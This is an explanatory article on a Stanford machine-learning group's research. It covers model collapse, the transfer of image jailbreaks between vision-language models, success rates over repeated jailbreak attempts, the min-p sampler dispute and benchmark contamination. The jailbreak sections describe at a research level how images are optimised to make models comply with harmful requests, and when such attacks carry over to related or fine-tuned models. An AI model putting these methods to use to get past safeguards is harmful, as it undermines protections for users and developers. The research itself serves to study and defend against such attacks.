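The position paper also estimates how long total collapse would take. In a simple model where each generation redraws D items from the previous one, the expected time until only one kind of item remains is proportional to D times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare material can disappear much sooner. In the same simple model, an item that occurs only once has about a 37% chance of being lost in the next generation.

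The authors' forecast allows for this. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare data, at an unknown rate, and think scaling laws may change. They reached this view by giving more weight to studies whose assumptions they considered realistic, above all the assumption that old data survive. That assumption is reasonable for the web, but three of the four authors had already taken a side in the dispute they were judging. A later summary, *Context Collapse* (2026), similarly concludes that accumulation can prevent catastrophe, while synthetic data still causes problems for scaling and generalisation.

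### Do image jailbreaks work on other models?

A jailbreak transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer matters because an attacker can use full access to an open model to build a jailbreak, then try it on a closed commercial one. Text jailbreaks built on open models had already worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, and altered images that fool one image classifier often fool others.

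In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images that jailbreak one vision-language model also jailbreak others. These models read text and pictures and answer in text. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and other safety groups, used more than 40 open models, 18 of them newly built. They optimised images to make a model comply with harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the answers were.

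The researchers built images to attack 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its target, and a single image worked for many different requests, but the images had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing a language model or an image encoder, the part that processes pictures, made no difference. The researchers then built images against three groups of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

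Image jailbreaks transferred only between closely related models. In one test, two models had identical starting points, but the second had trained on additional data. An image built to attack the first gave that model a harmfulness score of about 87.5% and raised the second's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Images also transferred to later versions of the same model, but by the time it had trained for three times as long, the score was only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Images built to attack eight closely related models together raised the score on most targets to near the maximum. The exception was a model whose developers had trained it in two stages instead of one.

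The attacks worked on every model they were built on, so weak attacks don't explain the failure to transfer. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, given the number and variety of models. But a failed search can't prove that no transferable image exists, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this. They used one general method, mostly on one suite of open models, and a single working example from someone else would refute a broader conclusion. Another group has claimed transfer between open models, though Schaeffer and colleagues point to important differences in how that group tested them.

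Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose two networks always give the same output for the same input, but their internal representations, the lists of numbers they compute along the way, are rotated relative to each other. A change to the input affects both networks equally. But a change to the first network's representation, if copied into the second, will probably point in an irrelevant direction there. With 1,000 dimensions, its effect on the second network is on average about 2.5% as large as on the first, and half the time it has the opposite sign.

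On this account, pictures behave like internal changes. Most of the vision-language models in these studies have a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and each model learns its own conversion. Text reaches all of them in much the same form. Gupta and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- Text jailbreaks built on two vision-language models at a time did transfer to others from the same suite, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.
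- Changes to the internal representations of language models mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning.
- Image attacks that skipped the connector also transferred.

The explanation fits the earlier failures and the exceptions among closely related models. It is incomplete, because real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the attacks on language models varied a lot from run to run. The researchers did not test models that process images and text together from the start, where another team had also failed to find transfer. The Llama result suggests that when a company lightly fine-tunes a public model, the new version may still be vulnerable to attacks built on the original.

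According to the paper, Schaeffer proposed the question, hypothesis and experimental settings, and Isha Gupta ran the experiments on language and vision-language models. Koyejo provided "overall mentorship and resources".

### What happens after many attempts?

A jailbreak that rarely works can still succeed if someone tries it often enough, just as a model may solve a hard problem on its hundredth attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

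pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The failure rate, (1 − *p*)^*k*, falls exponentially. At *p* = 10%, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after fifty.

Two earlier studies, one on mathematics and coding and one on jailbreaks, had found a slower pattern when they averaged over many tasks. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare, followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, an oral presentation at ICML 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed how both patterns can be true.

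If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). It is 10% after 9 attempts and still 1% after 99. Easy tasks usually succeed within a few attempts, so the average increasingly reflects the hard ones. After 99 attempts, more than 99% of the remaining failures come from tasks with a success rate below 5%.

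More generally, the group proved that average failures fall like *k*^(−b) if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. An even spread of tasks corresponds to b = 1. If hard tasks are more common, with b = 0.5, ten times as many attempts reduce failures only by a factor of about 3.2.

They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Individual tasks followed exponential curves, which was almost guaranteed because the attempts were independent. The distribution of difficulty is more informative, and it had the predicted concentration of very hard tasks where the average followed a power law. Llama 3 8B's average failures had fallen faster than any power law, and its distribution lacked that concentration because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed. The shape of the curve depended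 partly on how researchers had combined the results, as with the apparent jumps in ability.

This suggested a way to forecast success after many attempts using data from far fewer, by estimating the distribution of difficulty instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known answer, the group's first version cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. But it sorted tasks into bins by their observed success rates, which made tasks look harder than they were, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote both papers, so they were correcting their own work.

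The new method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two constants. It fits the constants to the number of successes and attempts on each task, then calculates the expected pass@k. It also directs more attempts to the tasks that look hardest, since they determine the result when *k* is large. Kazdan and Sullivan's team compared its forecasts with results from 10,000 real attempts per task and found them at least as good as those of older methods in every case tested. The team could not isolate how much directing attempts to harder-looking tasks contributed on real data, although it helped considerably in some simulations.

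The method assumes that every task has some chance of success and that this chance stays the same from one attempt to the next. If some tasks are impossible, forecasts will be too high for very large *k*. An attacker who learns from each failure violates the second assumption and could succeed much sooner than forecast.

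## How have the students carried this approach into alignment and evaluation research?

Schaeffer wrote much of his jailbreak research with AI safety researchers from outside the lab, especially Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma, Henry Sleight and John Hughes. He has published eight papers with at least one of the four, including four with all of them, beginning with the first model collapse paper in April 2024. Koyejo is an author of five of the eight. It is unclear which programme or employer first connected Schaeffer with these researchers. Schaeffer also acknowledges support from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grant.

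Schaeffer led two of the eight papers, one on image jailbreaks that failed to transfer and one on success after many attempts. He was a middle author on most of the others, which covered several kinds of attack and one defence. Six of the ten people who wrote the paper on many attempts had also worked on an earlier study of jailbreaking by repeated sampling. The safety research seems to have raised a puzzle, which the group then explained by asking, as it usually does, how averaging had shaped the result. Because the two groups shared authors, ideas could easily pass between them, but this doesn't show that the lab changed how the safety researchers work.

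The group has also questioned a common explanation in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The common explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. In two 2024 papers, Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman, Schaeffer, Koyejo and others proposed that some of this sharing arises by accident. If so, giving a network more neurons might not remove it.

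Other students have also worked on safety research. Joshua Kazdan led a study of how harmless-looking training data can undermine a model's refusals. Anka Reuel led *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the technical work needed to govern AI. Schaeffer was one of its many authors, so the survey is weak evidence of his influence on policy.

### The case for a refutations track

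Koyejo also co-wrote the proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track with Schaeffer and colleagues. They point out that machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which, unlike journals, lack permanent editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. A critic can post a comment, write a blog or submit to a less prominent venue, but few readers may notice. They mention a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples that had received 2% as many citations as the original.

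They doubt that better reviewing would solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to find errors that may take months to establish. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade. The authors therefore want conferences to review critiques of published papers under separate rules. Reviewers would ask whether a critique was correct, substantive, constructive and important. The conference would link it to the original paper, whose authors could respond. NeurIPS had already created a track for datasets and benchmarks because the main track gave people too little reason to work on them.

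The authors discuss three objections:

- **Critiques can already appear in the main track.** They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under attack, or have ties to its authors.
- **The track could encourage petty or hostile submissions.** They would reject minor complaints and require critics to discuss the research, not the researchers.
- **A refutation can itself be wrong.** They give an example in which critics of a defence against adversarial attacks found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Their answer is strict review with a role for the original authors.

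The first objection is stronger than they allow, because the emergent abilities paper was itself a critique and won one of the main track's highest awards. But that paper challenged a broad idea with many supporters, and a critique of a single paper may have a harder time. They acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and their case would be stronger if they compared acceptance rates for critiques and other papers of similar quality. In three of their five main examples of contested research, the critics include some of the proposal's own authors.

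No conference seems to have adopted the track so far. In April 2026, Schaeffer wrote in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that the field still had no mechanism for correcting itself. ICML says submissions to its 2026 main track "emphasize original research and novel results." NeurIPS has a journal track with 88 papers in 2026, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which invites reproducibility studies. A critique could reach the conference that way, but the journal track's stated purpose is to give journal papers more visibility.

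### The min-p dispute

Schaeffer and his co-authors offered their critique of min-p sampling as an example of what the track might publish. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its next-token probabilities more equal, so the text becomes more varied and eventually incoherent. Sampling methods, or samplers, can limit the damage by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-p, an established method, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Min-p keeps every token that is at least a chosen fraction as likely as the most likely one.

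Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with a total of 90% keeps the first three. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets its cutoff at 8% and keeps only the first. If the top token had a probability of just 10%, the cutoff would fall to 1%, so min-p allows more options when no single token is very likely.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported in *Turning Up the Heat* that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their paper received the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, another major conference, which selected it for an oral presentation. A Stanford PhD student then spent three months trying to improve on min-p. According to Schaeffer's blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), the student concluded that the samplers were all about equally good and that selective reporting could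 make any of them look best.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed Nguyen and colleagues' evidence for min-p sampling, starting with a study in which people rated stories for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the ratings they collected for basic sampling, which uses temperature alone, although these made up a third of the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests comparing min-p with basic sampling and top-p on both measures at three temperatures, using the settings intended to produce more diverse text. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the 5% level, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

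This undermines the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that the samplers were equal. Min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, although most of the gaps were small. Everyone also read the same three stories for each setting, so a sampler could have scored well because it happened to produce three good ones, a problem that more raters could not fix.

The critics next tested samplers on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They used nine models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, with 31 temperatures and up to six further settings per sampler. This took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips. Trying more settings usually produces a higher best score, even if the method is no better, so they compared the samplers after equal amounts of tuning and found that most performed about the same. In a second run, with a corrected prompt format,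 min-p did better on two models.

The disagreement is partly about how to compare samplers. Nguyen and colleagues compared them at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. In their results for the Mistral 7B model on GSM8K, min-p scored 18.4% at a temperature of 1.5, while top-p scored 0.7%. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2%. Min-p loses much less accuracy at high temperatures, but a user who wants correct answers can lower the temperature.

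After the critics contacted them, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. The number came from a search for the method's name that returned many false matches. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversaw the reviews, had praised the method's adoption. Schaeffer later called the figures "fabricated". The evidence shows a serious error but not an intent to deceive. The revised paper instead cites the popularity of software that includes min-p as an option, which Schaeffer and colleagues still consider misleading.

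Nguyen and colleagues also ran a new human study. They explained that the software in the first one had applied the temperature after discarding unlikely tokens, which weakened the effect of both min-p and top-p. The new study reversed the order and asked people to rate complete stories. Average quality scores out of ten were:

| Temperature | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.1 | Top-p at 0.95 | Min-p at 0.05 |
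|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues took the large gaps at high temperatures as confirmation of min-p's main advantage. The critics replied that min-p itself did worse at those temperatures than at lower ones, so the gaps were no reason to use high temperatures.

That reply depends partly on one disputed number. Nguyen and colleagues' table gives min-p at 0.05 a diversity score of 7.80 at temperature 2, the highest in the study. A writer might accept lower quality for that much diversity. The critics say the published data give 5.80. If so, this setting is worse in both quality and diversity than min-p at temperature 1.

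The critique led to corrections and a new experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for discussions that improved the paper, but they kept their central claim. The critics conclude that samplers perform about equally after equal tuning. This conclusion rests mainly on one benchmark, and they say it needs more research.

Schaeffer says that conferences have rejected the critique more than once. According to him, the team added a second case study after reviewers objected to the focus on one paper, and ICML 2026 then sent the critique for an ethics review over its accusatory tone. An award-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper used min-p to test whether a different sampler could make language models' answers less alike. The answers stayed similar, and the paper concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity.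 Even if it does, testing one sampler can't rule out the others.

### Training on the test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a benchmark as a serious experiment, something Schaeffer had joked about in a 2023 satire. Most earlier experiments on contamination had used multiple-choice questions or classification. In a generative evaluation, a model may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens correctly to benefit from a memorised worked solution.

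The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Models trained on ten copies or fewer solved almost none of the problems, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned to solve the problems.

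Cross-entropy on the test solutions was much more sensitive. The researchers fitted a scaling law to the uncontaminated models and estimated that these models' error would never fall below 3.59, even with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had seen even one copy of the test had a lower error. The researchers describe one copy as worth more than an infinite amount of computing power. However, the estimate extrapolates from five small models, and a single copy barely changed the number of problems solved.

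The proportion of contaminated data also matters. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.02% of the training data for the largest model in the study. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, it would be about one part in seven million. In the study, training for longer on fresh text diluted the benefit.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems reduced test error for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and increased it for models that had seen more, apparently because those models forgot some of the memorised solutions. A drop in a model's benchmark score after fine-tuning might therefore be due to fading memorisation.

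Random sampling also disrupts memorisation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Long solutions suffered most. The researchers modelled the error at token *t* as E + A·t^(−α), where E is the part that never disappears. There are three cases:

- **E is above zero:** the chance of reproducing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If the error stayed at 0.01 per token, a model would complete 37% of 100-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones.
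- **E is close to zero and α is at most 1:** the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero.
- **E is close to zero and α is above 1:** the model becomes certain so quickly that it can reproduce a solution of any length with a fixed chance of success.

The researchers call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" because it exposes memorised answers. It may do so less clearly when a large model has memorised a solution but can also solve the problem. The researchers could not test this because their models were too small to do much mathematics.

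The study's most immediate practical effect may come from a bug the team found along the way. The bug was in a widely used program for running benchmarks, maintained by EleutherAI, a research group that makes open AI tools. When the researchers gave the program MATH's own reference solutions, it marked only about 70% as correct. They worked with its developers to raise this to 100%, and warned that some mathematics scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. Two of the paper's authors are from EleutherAI.

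### Altered problems and machine-checked proofs

Miranda's benchmarks make memorisation less useful. Putnam-AXIOM, which appeared at ICML 2025, takes problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and adds altered versions of some of them. A model that has memorised the original answer should do worse on the altered problem, while one that understands the method should do about equally well. The contamination study applied the same idea to MATH problems by changing their numbers. Miranda also lists a companion set of 1,000 solutions that people graded for partial credit, which returns to his argument about the pupil who forgets to carry a one.

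VeriBench tests whether AI coding agents can write programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and prove that the programs are correct. A valid proof covers every input that the specification allows. This is a stricter standard than that of most coding benchmarks, which check a program's results only on selected inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

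The specification can still be wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The benchmark therefore moves some of the difficulty from checking programs to stating exactly what they should do.

Miranda connects this work to alignment in an April 2026 essay, *Asking the Right Question: Formal Methods as Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. A proof checker could help because it can verify an argument that no person has time to read, but only for requirements that someone can state precisely. Miranda also co-founded a Stanford group for AI and Lean. Reviewers recommended VeriBench for an oral presentation at a 2025 workshop, which is evidence of interest but not yet of wide use.

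Other members of the lab have focused on what benchmark scores mean. Sang Truong led the work on item response scaling laws, one of 28 entries in *Research*, the publication list of AIMS, a Stanford group devoted to AI measurement. Another entry, from 2026, applies two ideas from psychological testing to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities do not agree too closely. If a reasoning benchmark ranked models exactly as a vocabulary test did, it would be hard to say what either one measured. The list also includes several of Schaeffer's papers with Koyejo, so AIMS is better understood as an extension of their work than as a group that took it up independently.

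### Attention outside the field

The emergent abilities paper has reached readers well beyond machine learning. Miranda lists coverage in *The New York Times*, *Forbes* and *American Scientist*, and says that the White House cited the group's work in its 2024 *Economic Report of the President*. The passage he quotes describes the report's general purpose but not how the government's economists used the research. The citation shows that they knew of the work, but doesn't establish that it changed a policy.

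TIME included Koyejo in its 2026 TIME100 AI list. The recognition is for him and his research as a whole, so it can't be credited to individual students.
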